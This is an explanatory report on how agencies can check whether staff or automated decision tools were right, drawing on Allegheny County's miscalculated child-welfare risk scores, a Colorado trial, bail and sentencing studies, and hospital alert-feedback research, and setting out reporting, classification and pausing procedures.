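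Even if staff reported every case of harmful advice, finding none in 20,589 visits would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 6,900 (the upper 95 percent limit, using a standard approximation for zero cases, 3 ÷ 20,589). If staff reported only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1 in 690, or roughly 580 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

A better way to look for harmful advice is to choose visits at random and compare the notes from before and after the clinician saw the advice. Penda's quality team did this with 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, and found no unsafe advice. By the same approximation, that version could still have given unsafe advice in as many as 3 percent of cases.

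## Checking whether the staff or the tool was right

When a screener says a score is wrong, an investigator can recompute it to find out whether the software did what its designers specified. She can also ask other experienced staff to judge the case without seeing the score, or look at what happened to the family afterwards. These checks can give different answers. The software may have miscalculated a score in a case that the screener also misjudged, and a child may come to no harm after a careless decision.

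### Recomputing the score

Suppose a screener reports that a mother received a score of 6 and says the mother has five earlier reports. An engineer recomputes the score twice, once from the source records as they stood at the time of the call and once from today's records.

| Score shown | From the records at the time | From today's records | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 15 | The software read the records wrongly |
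| 6 | 6 | 15 | The records changed after the call |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | The software followed its specification |

An engineer who uses only today's records can't tell a miscounted history from one that reached the database a week late. To recover the old records, the agency needs a dated copy of the database or a log of every change. It should also save the inputs each time the tool runs, so the engineer can see which input was wrong.

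The source records may be wrong. If a clerk attached these five reports to another woman with the same name, all three scores will match but be too low. The engineer should therefore check the inputs with the most weight against the original documents, and correct any errors one at a time to see how much each changed the score.

### Allegheny's miscalculated scores

The error in Allegheny County's tool is the best-documented case of staff working with wrong scores. The tool's first version showed the highest score for any child, whether for removal or for a new referral. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the referral.

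Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could leave out part of a parent's long history. Other mismatches were harmless, such as when staff changed who was listed as the alleged perpetrator between the call and the recalculation. Separately, newborns received a score of 0 for the first four months, although the scale starts at 1.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which covers 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores shown on screen with corrected ones. They later published a revised and extended version with a slightly different sample. In its 10,946 referrals after the launch, the displayed score was too low in 53 percent, too high in 24 percent and exactly right in 22 percent. Most of the errors were small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a mandatory flag (69 percent) didn't show one. Another 41 referrals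 showed a flag they should not have had.

Screeners investigated referrals at a higher rate when the displayed score was too low, so they were not following the tool blindly. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the 2020 paper found that staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated families for services, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

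Staff also screened in 66 percent of all flagged referrals but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. This difference is much weaker evidence because chance could explain it. With about 41 mistaken flags, the 95 percent confidence interval around 57 percent runs from roughly 42 to 72 percent.

The later version points out a more serious difficulty: the error wasn't random. A query that wrongly returns zero causes the largest errors for families whose true count is above zero. The researchers therefore compared referrals with the same *correct* score, adjusting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. Underestimated referrals still had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. They were apparently riskier than their correct scores suggested, so staff may have been responding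 to that extra risk rather than to anything odd about the score.

The later results for the 41 mistaken flags are weak evidence of automation bias. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these referrals than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The sample is too small to confirm this, but the study still can't show that staff resist a wrong instruction as well as they resist a wrong number.

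Neither paper shows that screeners noticed the fault. A screener who read the mother's file and sent an investigator would have made a "corrective override" even if she never looked at the score. Both papers suggest it helped that staff could open the original records and that many had learned the job before the tool arrived. They also suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the error. A screener who saw "earlier placements: 0" beside a file listing three would have had something specific to report. But she might instead have trusted the summary and not opened the file.

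The researchers could also test only some of the overrides. When staff screened out a family, they did not order an investigation, so the researchers had no comparable result for that family.

### Reviewing a case without the score

A blind review can cover families that nobody investigated. It resembles the peer test used in a just culture, in which experienced staff from another office read the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without knowing the outcome. For a blind review, the agency also removes the tool's score and the decision from the file. Two reviewers read each file separately and say what they would have done and why.

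Preparing the files takes care because a supervisor's written justification for an override usually reveals both the score and the decision, but may also be the only record that the school had seen the children that morning. Someone outside the review should copy such facts into the file without her conclusion. The caller's tone of voice will be missing unless the agency kept a recording.

Suppose an agency sends two reviewers 80 files, 40 with overrides and 40 in which staff agreed with the score. On the overrides, both reviewers side with the staff in 21 cases and with the tool in 9, and they disagree with each other in the other 10. The agency should report all three numbers, because making the reviewers settle the 10 by discussion would hide the fact that a quarter of the overrides had no obvious answer. Among the 40 agreements, the reviewers might reject 6 decisions. These are especially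 useful to find because nobody was likely to complain about them.

Reviewers can also read a file twice, first without the fact that the screener relied on and then with it. If they would investigate at first but close the case once they learn that the alleged abuser is in jail, that fact accounts for the disagreement between the screener and the tool. If they would close the case either way, the screener may have been right for a reason she didn't mention.

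Clinicians override most medication alerts, and hospitals have used expert reviewers to judge whether those overrides were appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) gathered studies of these reviews in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from about 29 percent to 100 percent, varying by type of alert. A hospital therefore has to review its own overrides separately for each type of alert rather than borrow a figure from elsewhere, since doctors may be right to ignore nearly all warnings about one drug combination but wrong to ignore those about doses for patients with failing kidneys.

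Reviewers can share the staff's mistakes, a problem the peer test also has. Only evidence from outside the profession, such as hospital records, is likely to expose these shared mistakes.

### Why half the outcomes may be missing

The outcome that would show whether a decision was right is visible only for people who received one of the two possible decisions. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the "label" is the outcome. For example, court staff can see whether a defendant misses his hearing only if a judge releases him, and hotline staff can find out what an investigator would have found only if they send one.

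The following invented figures show what this does to a check of 100 overrides.

| Override | Cases | Investigation found a need for services | Investigation found none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, staff screened in | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| High score, staff screened out | 50 | n/a | n/a | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 35 | 50 |

If a need for services counts as proof that an investigation was right, staff were right in 15 of the 50 cases with a known result. That 30 percent rate can't be applied to all 100 overrides, because the results for the 50 screened-out families are unknown. If none of those families needed help, staff were right in 65 of the 100 overrides, and if all of them did, staff were right in 15. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent, and collecting another thousand overrides of the same kind would not narrow that range.

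Even the known half is open to argument. Screeners have to act on risk, so sending an investigator may have been reasonable in many of the 35 cases where the investigator found nothing. A fairer test would compare the 15 in 50 with the rate among all low-scoring families, but hotline staff don't know that rate either, because they close most of those families' referrals without a visit.

The agency could fill part of the gap by investigating a random sample of the families it would normally screen out. If it visited 20 of the 50 and found that 4 needed services, it could estimate that about 10 of the 50 did, with a wide margin of error. This would give clear evidence, but it would put some families through an investigation that nobody thought they needed, so the agency would need legal and ethical approval.

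Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, differences between judges can help show whether the judge or the tool was right. If one judge releases 60 percent of defendants and another releases 80 percent of a similar group, the more lenient judge's results give some evidence of how people the stricter judge would have detained behave when released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used such differences to study bail decisions. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it didn't have.

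The finding that most judges override badly is the strongest evidence against assuming that an experienced person who rejects a score has a good reason. But an average across all judges hides those who override well, and a court that banned overrides would lose their good overrides too. An agency with enough cases should compare individual decision-makers, then interview those whose overrides turn out well to learn what they look at.

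In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. These departures look like errors if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime, and a prediction of reoffending can't show that she is wrong.

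### A trial with outcomes for every child

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills avoided much of the selective labels problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not an agency investigates. Their trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams could open a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the rest, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

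The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. They started counting visits 30 days after the referral, so that a medical check arranged by an investigator wouldn't be counted as new harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Admissions for injury fell by 21 percent, from an average of 0.17 per child, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068).

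Teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They weren't simply following the score, because they investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the tool and didn't become more likely to investigate children with high scores. The children they screened out came to less harm afterwards than those screened out by teams without the tool. Investigators, who didn't see the score, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

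Among children with the highest score, 20, those whom teams screened out without seeing the score later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the children they screened out later had harm only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. The difference is large but based on few children (p = 0.070). It suggests that when teams saw a 20 and overrode it, they were fairly good at recognising which families they could safely leave alone. Requiring them to investigate every child who scored 20 would have added many visits and probably prevented little further harm.

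Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They could only partly work this out from hospital records, because nobody knows how an investigated child would have fared without an investigation. They filled the gaps with assumptions that favoured the tool, using data from the group whose teams had no access to it.

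| | The score would have led to an investigation | The score would not have led to one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the recorded harm | Assume no more harm without the visit |
| Staff did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm |

The researchers then varied the assumed benefit of an investigation. At values they considered realistic, staff with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, although the difference could be due to chance. The tool's poor performance is less surprising given that its inputs didn't include the current allegation. A model that included it might do better.

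The trial supports leaving the decision with staff in this county, but it doesn't show that any particular override was right, because it compared teams with and without the score and didn't assign overrides at random. The main result was barely statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and a simple count of separate visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). They found no clear effect on removals or new reports. The teams had about five members and access to nearly all the records behind the score, which a judge alone in a busy courtroom may not have.

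### Did Allegheny's staff reduce racial disparities?

Allegheny adopted its tool partly to reduce racial bias, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research group GroupLens of a paper by Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the tool alone would have produced a larger gap between Black and white children than Allegheny's staff did.

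The county then told the researchers it had used different data for its own analysis. Some identity numbers in the researchers' files had mixed up several children, and the county had a better way to exclude families with open cases. The team repeated its calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). If the county had investigated every child with a high-risk score, it would have screened in 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

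The new analysis reversed another result. It found the tool alone 2 points less accurate than staff, whereas the first analysis had found it 4.5 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. They also doubted that accuracy at predicting removals was a fair test of screeners, who weren't trying to predict them. The reversal is a good reason to have the agency confirm the identity numbers and exclusions before publishing such a check.

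Part of the 17.9-point gap may arise because the imagined rule would investigate more families than staff did. It would have screened in about 59 percent of the Black and white children in the data, while staff screened in about 47 percent. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used a fairer comparison, in which using the tool alone would lead to investigations of the same share of referrals as staff chose. In that comparison, the gap was 15 points for the tool and 9 for staff. Staff followed recommendations about equally for both groups, so their smaller gap came from other information they used.

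Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied what changed when the county introduced the tool, using referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children. The tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-scoring referrals that the county's default covered. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent.

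| Analysis | Gap before the tool | Gap for staff with the tool | Gap for the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later version | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 points | 3.3 points smaller | Not estimated |

The findings of Cheng's team and of Rittenhouse and colleagues can both be true, because the gap could be widest for the tool alone, narrower for staff alone and narrowest for the two together. A county needs to compare staff who use the tool with the tool alone when deciding whether to make the score binding, and with staff who don't have the tool when deciding whether to buy it. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the tool-only comparison purely theoretical because the designers never meant the tool to work without people. That is true, but the comparison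 still helps in judging what would be lost if supervisors stopped overriding the default.

The results in the middle column do disagree, though. The other two analyses found that the gap hardly changed after the launch. They stop in 2017 or 2018, while Rittenhouse and colleagues include later years and a revised version of the tool, which may explain some of the difference. The result from Rittenhouse and colleagues assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Screening rates for the two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so a check by independent researchers would be welcome.

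A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that decisions improved, because staff could also close it by investigating more white families for no reason or by ignoring Black children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and unnecessary investigations became less common for both groups. But they identified these errors by later removals, which depend partly on the agency's own decisions. Hospital records for Allegheny's families, split by race and decision, would be a better test.

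### A rule for classing a report

An investigator can use the following rule to consistently turn these checks into a finding on each report. It starts with the easiest and most definite check.

| Class | What the investigator must find | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The displayed output differs from what the specification gives for the records at the time | The tool counted none of a mother's five earlier reports |
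| Design limit | The output met the specification, but a verified fact or aim outside the model made it misleading for the decision | The score was high because of a father who was in jail |
| Staff error | The output met the specification, and the claim against it proved false or blind reviewers with the same facts rejected it | A screener thought the father was in jail, but he had been home for a month |
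| Unresolved | The evidence doesn't support any other class | Nobody saved the inputs, or the reviewers disagreed |

The investigator first recomputes the score. If the original score was wrong, she classes the report as a malfunction, even if the screener misunderstood the cause or would have made the same decision anyway, because engineers need to know about the fault. If the score was right, she checks the fact that the screener relied on. If that fact is true, blind reviewers read the file with and without it. If including the fact changes their decision to match the screener's, she classes the report as a design limit.

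A reviewer should class a report as a staff error only when there is positive evidence that the screener was wrong. Failing to find a fault in the software isn't enough, since the screener may have heard something in the caller's voice that was never recorded in the file. Reports classed as staff errors should lead to training or a clearer display, because if ten screeners make the same mistake, the tool's design probably makes that mistake more likely.

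A staff member's claim about the tool and their decision about the family need separate entries, because a person can be wrong about one and right about the other. This may be true of the supervisor who attributed a score of 19 to a dead grandmother.

One child's later outcome shouldn't decide how a complaint is classified, because the scores are probabilities. Outcomes are useful when the investigator can compare a group of cases, such as all referrals involving a custody dispute, including those nobody complained about.

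Many reports will probably stay unresolved at first, especially if the agency hasn't been saving the tool's inputs. The investigator should store these reports so that engineers can search them by date, software version and type of family. If the engineers later discover that a query returned zeros throughout March, they can recompute the scores for that month's unresolved reports and classify some of those reports as malfunctions.

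## Running a permanent reporting channel and answering reports

Interviews with hotline staff can't reveal faults that a later software update introduces. Staff therefore need a permanent way to report problems, and someone has to read their reports, get faults repaired and reply. Most research on such channels comes from hospitals, where records software shows alerts millions of times a year and usually lets staff type a reason for rejecting one. Many of these alerts follow simple rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. A mistake in one rule is easier to trace than a mistake in a risk score with hundreds of variables, so an agency that uses a risk score can expect repairs to take longer than they did in these studies.

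### Choosing the channels

An agency will probably need several channels, because each one misses failures that another can catch. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Channel | Burden on staff | Likely yield | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed override reasons | A few seconds each | Many comments, mostly about the case and not the tool | Misleading output that staff accepted |
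| Feedback link beside the output | Under a minute | Few comments, but more of them about the tool | Staff who are too busy to click |
| Help-desk tickets | Five to ten minutes | Obvious malfunctions, with a person to question | Small oddities that staff have got used to |
| Incident reports | Fifteen minutes or more | Detailed accounts of harm and near misses | Harm that nobody noticed or connected with the tool |
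| Regular case reviews | An hour or two a month for a small group | Failure modes that show up only across several cases | Assumptions that reviewers share with staff |

The effort of reporting matters because staff report during their busiest hours. A screener with six calls waiting might type four words in a box, but she won't fill in an incident form about a score that was slightly too high.

### What staff type when they reject an alert

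Typed reasons for overriding an alert are easy to collect, but most are useless. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overridden alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors chose a reason from a menu and could then type their own. They typed something for only 13,461 overrides, or 0.3 percent. Of those entries, 68 percent were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", which left about one meaningful comment for every thousand overrides.

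The menu was little better at collecting reasons. Doctors chose "Physician Approved Override," which gives no reason, for 43 percent of overrides, and the menu's "No Overridden Reason Selected" option accounted for another 38 percent.

Staff could have reported many problems. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overridden alerts and judged that a fifth should not have appeared under the system's own rules. The share across all alerts may differ, because the pharmacists checked similar numbers of most alert types, including rare ones. But doctors on the wards met more than three alerts for every drug they ordered, which is probably why they stopped giving reasons for overriding them.

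Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert gets more comments, but it also interrupts their work. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease at 15 American primary-care clinics. The alert blocked the screen until the doctor accepted it, postponed it or gave a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode it 742 times and typed 98 comments, about 13 for every 100 overrides. Some gave a medical reason, such as an earlier allergic reaction to the drug. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert in this software). This was a real design problem, because the alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record, often before the doctor and patient had spoken.

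Doctors could also avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", which they did 182 times. In four cases, a doctor appears to have ordered a drug by mistake through the alert. Samal and colleagues cite earlier research linking such errors to alerts that block the screen. An agency should therefore require a reason only for a few important decisions and keep typing one optional for the rest.

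### Finding broken rules from irritated comments

Even a few comments can be valuable if someone reads them. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a large hospital group in Boston, noticed by chance that some override comments sounded angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then tested whether such comments could help engineers find faulty alerts.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules at Partners produced at least one alert, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. Aaron read up to 50 comments for each of these 120, 4,868 in all, and checked them against the patient's record and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as "broken" if at least one of its alerts contradicted the rule's logic, and as open to improvement if it had followed its logic but did not account for an important fact in the patient's record. After a second researcher reviewed her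 findings, the two researchers classed 62 rules as broken and 13 as open to improvement, and found no fault in the other 45.

More than a quarter of all active rules had a fault, and the true figure may be higher because the team didn't examine rules with fewer than ten comments. But a single wrong alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so a "broken" rule could still have been right most of the time.

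The researchers then tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules to see which put the 75 faulty ones near the top. They gave each rule a score from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rule's alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 49 percent |
| Share of its comments containing irritated words or punctuation | 16 | 72 percent |
| Share of its comments that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 | 74 percent |

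Twenty rules picked at random would have included 12 or 13 faulty ones, so counting comments did worse than chance. Staff often comment on a good alert to explain something about the patient. Irritation was a better sign of a faulty rule, although the gain over chance was modest because most of these rules were faulty. The researchers also built their list of irritated words from the same hospitals' comments, so it may do worse elsewhere. The classifier did slightly better, but someone had to label a sample of comments by hand.

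The comments also often pointed to the cause. One rule warned doctors if a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. One doctor objected, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". Engineers found that the alert appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word where the rule expected a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the repair, the alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

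Partners didn't use the classifier because it decided that its staff could read every comment. Each day, the engineers who maintain the alerts receive an email with the previous day's comments, and the software highlights the irritated ones. A smaller agency doesn't need even this setup. At the hypothetical hotline with 110 overrides a year, one person could read all the written reasons in a few minutes a week.

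### Feedback links and same-day repairs

A separate feedback link produces fewer comments than an override box, but they arrive faster and are more often about the tool. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) compared the two at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2019 to June 2022. Every alert showed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking one opened a comment box, and the software recorded which alert and patient the comment was about.

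| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
| Comments typed when overriding | 393,444 (1.8 percent) | 229,826 (0.9 percent) |
| Comments through the faces | 2,033 (0.009 percent) | 606 (0.002 percent) |

The link quickly alerted engineers at one of the two sites to a serious mistake they had made. They had designed an alert to warn anaesthetists about patients taking a certain type of antidepressant. To make it easier to take a screenshot for a manual, someone changed the rule so that the alert appeared for every adult, and the altered version accidentally went live. Complaints came in through the faces within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team repaired the rule within four hours. By then, the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in one or two encounters a day. The help desk passed on the same complaint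 much later.

Other comments led to repairs that the engineers would not have thought of themselves. One alert asked doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team", and a doctor at a small community hospital complained that it was unhelpful. The engineers contacted the doctor and learned that the hospital had no such teams, so the alert had been appearing for every patient. They turned it off at that hospital.

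A frown without a comment was no use, because the team couldn't tell whether the user disliked the alert or the software in general. Reading the override comments took the team at Mass General Brigham about an hour each working day, and looking into particular cases took another half hour. At roughly 450 comments a day, the hour of reading works out to about eight seconds per comment.

Some staff mistook the override box for a way to contact colleagues. They typed messages such as "implant is MRI compatible", which never reached the people doing the scan. A few typed their passwords. A label beside the box should state who reads the comments and when, and warn staff not to use the box for anything urgent about a patient.

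Rubins and colleagues left out predictive models because neither site had yet built an equivalent way to collect feedback on them. An agency that buys a risk score should check whether it includes a feedback link, and ask for one if it doesn't.

### Failures that nobody complains about

Staff complain about alerts that bother them but rarely notice when an alert fails to appear. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that malfunctions were widespread, often long-lasting, and particularly hard to detect when they stopped an alert from appearing. Common causes included software upgrades, changes to codes and accidental edits to rules.

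*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) gives nine examples of software ignoring or mishandling how a patient takes a drug. User comments led to the discovery of three, all involving alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have. One told doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that prevents organ rejection, in patients who were only using it as eye drops.

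Several of the other cases drew no complaints. One alert was supposed to suggest treatment for smokers who weren't receiving any. Its list of treatments included varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the software added it to the list automatically, so smokers who used the spray no longer triggered the alert. No doctor complained, and one of the researchers found the problem after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

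A risk score that is too low for a family nobody is worried about would be just as hard to spot. An agency can look for such failures by running a set of invented families with known correct scores through the tool every night and after every update. It can also track how often each score or alert appears and investigate sudden changes. Aaron and colleagues point out that this tracking misses rules that have been wrong since launch, because nothing changes, but staff comments can expose them if the alert annoys people.

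### Regular reviews with the people who use the tool

In a regular review, a group looks at patterns across many cases and asks staff to explain them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. Using data from January to June 2023, the researchers counted overrides of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. Override counts were steady for eight of these alerts and had risen sharply for the other three.

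The team showed the results to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and engineers, who could review the main alerts in a single session. The panel could explain many overrides. For example, doctors overrode 99 percent of one alert about unchecked medication lists because it appeared whenever they opened a list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. Regulations or hospital policy required several of the other alerts.

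The panel didn't recognise one of the three alerts with rising overrides. It warned staff when a patient with an infection wasn't under the right isolation precautions, and its overrides had jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Clinical staff and managers explained that the hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and that many of the site's nurses were new and felt that checking isolation rules was the infection-control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to that team, in a form that wouldn't interrupt their work.

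An engineer looking only at the code would have closed this case as "no fault found". Still, the method starts from overrides, so it can't find alerts that fail to appear or bad advice that staff follow. The researchers give no override figures from after the redesign, so it isn't clear how well the redesign worked. A hotline could use the same approach each quarter by showing a group of screeners a chart of overrides and a dozen cases. It should add a few cases in which staff agreed with the score.

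### What a usable report contains

A usable report identifies the exact run of the tool and includes what the person saw, expected and did. An engineer can't test a comment such as "score wrong again". This example report uses the invented hotline case of the mother whose five earlier reports the tool had missed.

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Case number, date and time | Referral 4471, Tuesday, 10:20 a.m. | Software |
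| Version of the tool and saved inputs | Version 3.2, inputs attached | Software |
| Exact output and anything else on the screen | Score of 6, default to screen out | Software |
| What seems wrong | "Too low. Mum has five earlier reports." | Screener |
| Where she saw the evidence | The family's history screen | Screener |
| What she did | Overrode the default and sent an investigator | Screener |
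| Whether anyone may be in danger now | "Not this family. Maybe others." | Screener |
| Whether it has happened before | "A colleague had a strangely low score yesterday." | Screener |
| How to reach her | Extension 212 | Screener |

The software can fill in three of the nine fields, so the screener should need only a minute or two. The form shouldn't have a field for the cause of the problem, because staff often guess wrong about what drives a score and an engineer might then investigate the wrong thing. Only the person who handles reports should receive her name, and she should have the same protection from discipline that the employer would promise for an interview.

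### One report from entry to reply

The analyst on duty reads the screener's report at 10:30. She first asks whether a child may be in danger now and whether the same fault could be affecting other referrals. An investigator is already on the way to this family. But if the tool is missing earlier reports, it may be giving other families scores that are too low, so she treats the report as urgent. A complaint about confusing wording on the screen could have waited for the monthly review.

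She phones the screener, gets her colleague's case number and passes both to an engineer. He opens the saved inputs and finds that the tool recorded zero earlier reports for each mother. He runs the first referral again on a test copy and gets 6. When he enters the five reports by hand, he gets 15. He also gets 15 with last week's version of the software, which suggests that an update on Thursday night caused the fault. The update changed the code for a closed report from "C" to "CL", but the tool still counted only reports marked "C". Under the rule for classing reports, this is a malfunction.

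At 11:15, the hotline manager hides the score from all screeners and tells them why. The engineer recalculates the 70 referrals the tool has scored since Thursday night and finds that 26 scores were too low. Screeners had closed 11 of those 26 referrals. Supervisors reread all 11 that afternoon, starting with three whose corrected scores are 18 or more, and send investigators to four families. This review is easy to forget once the software works again, but it protects children whose referrals were closed after the tool scored them too low.

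The engineer corrects the code and runs the new version on the 70 referrals and on 200 older ones with known scores, to check that it changes only the scores that were wrong. He also adds a made-up case, a mother with five closed reports, to the nightly tests. A 100-day average like the one Douglas County monitors would barely have changed in five days, so he sets up a daily count of families with no recorded history. The manager turns the score back on at noon on Wednesday.

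The analyst then writes to the screener: "You were right. The tool stopped counting closed reports after Thursday's update. We have repaired it, rechecked 70 referrals and sent investigators to four families whose cases we had closed." She sends everyone else a similar note without the screener's name, so people who worked over the weekend can raise any other case that worries them.

In many replies, the analyst will have to say that the score was right or that she can't tell whether it was. If it was right, she should explain what she checked and what she found. If she can't tell, she should say so and keep the report for later. A reply that only defends the score may discourage further reports, as seems to have happened in Allegheny County. Rubins and colleagues try to answer every comment, and find that users are often grateful and go on to mention other problems.

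### Who can pause the tool

Someone on every shift should be able to pause the tool without waiting for a committee or the vendor. At a hotline, this person could be the duty manager. The faulty antidepressant alert reached more than 2,000 patient encounters in four hours, and a panel that meets every two months would have acted too late. Restarting the tool is less urgent, so the agency can require approval from both the engineer who tested the repair and a senior manager.

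Pausing a working tool because of one odd result could also do harm. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, children came to slightly less harm when teams could see the score. The manager should be able to choose a narrower response, such as suspending the automatic default, hiding scores for one group of families or adding a warning to the screen. The agency also needs a written plan for working without the tool. Hotline staff can go back to reading the records, as they do in Douglas County for urgent referrals that arrive before the score. A hospital that turns off a sepsis alert may need nurses to check some patients more often until it is back on.

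### What to send the vendor

A vendor that gets a complaint without details will probably reply that it can't reproduce the problem. The agency should send the vendor the version number, the time of the run, the inputs with names removed, the output on the screen, the output the specification calls for, and the steps that reproduce the difference. It should also say how many cases the fault may have affected and whether the tool is paused. The vendor doesn't need to know which screener reported the fault.

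The contract should settle these matters before the first failure. It can require the vendor to save the inputs for every run, give the agency access to them, answer urgent reports within a few hours and announce every update in advance. It should also require the vendor to warn its other customers. Several hospitals had separately made the same mistake with timolol eye drops, which treat high pressure in the eye. Their alerts treated the drops as heart medicine, so they did not suggest heart medicine for patients who needed it.

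### How Allegheny responded to its screeners

Allegheny County added the current allegation to the model at screeners' request. It also changed the display, so that when a referral meets the conditions for a default decision, the screener now sees the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" and no number.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that leadership drove the changes in its policies on the tool, but that the changes also reflect input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. It doesn't specify which comments led to which changes, so a screener who had complained about the display couldn't tell whether anyone had acted on the complaint. A public list of reports and the changes that followed would be more convincing and give staff a reason to send more reports.

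The labels may help, since staff no longer have to work out what a score of 19 means. But they also hide some faults. If an error lowers a score from 12 to 3 for a family with older children, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" either way. The software should save the number and attach it to any report, even if staff never see it.

The county also plans to train new screeners in how the tool works and to give screeners tailored feedback on overrides that improve or weaken their performance. It may also show several scores for different outcomes. These plans address the complaint that nobody had explained the score. They do less for screeners who felt that the county discounted their feedback, because the planned feedback goes from the county to its staff. The county's list of future tasks doesn't include answering reports about the tool.

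### Robodebt and warnings that changed nothing

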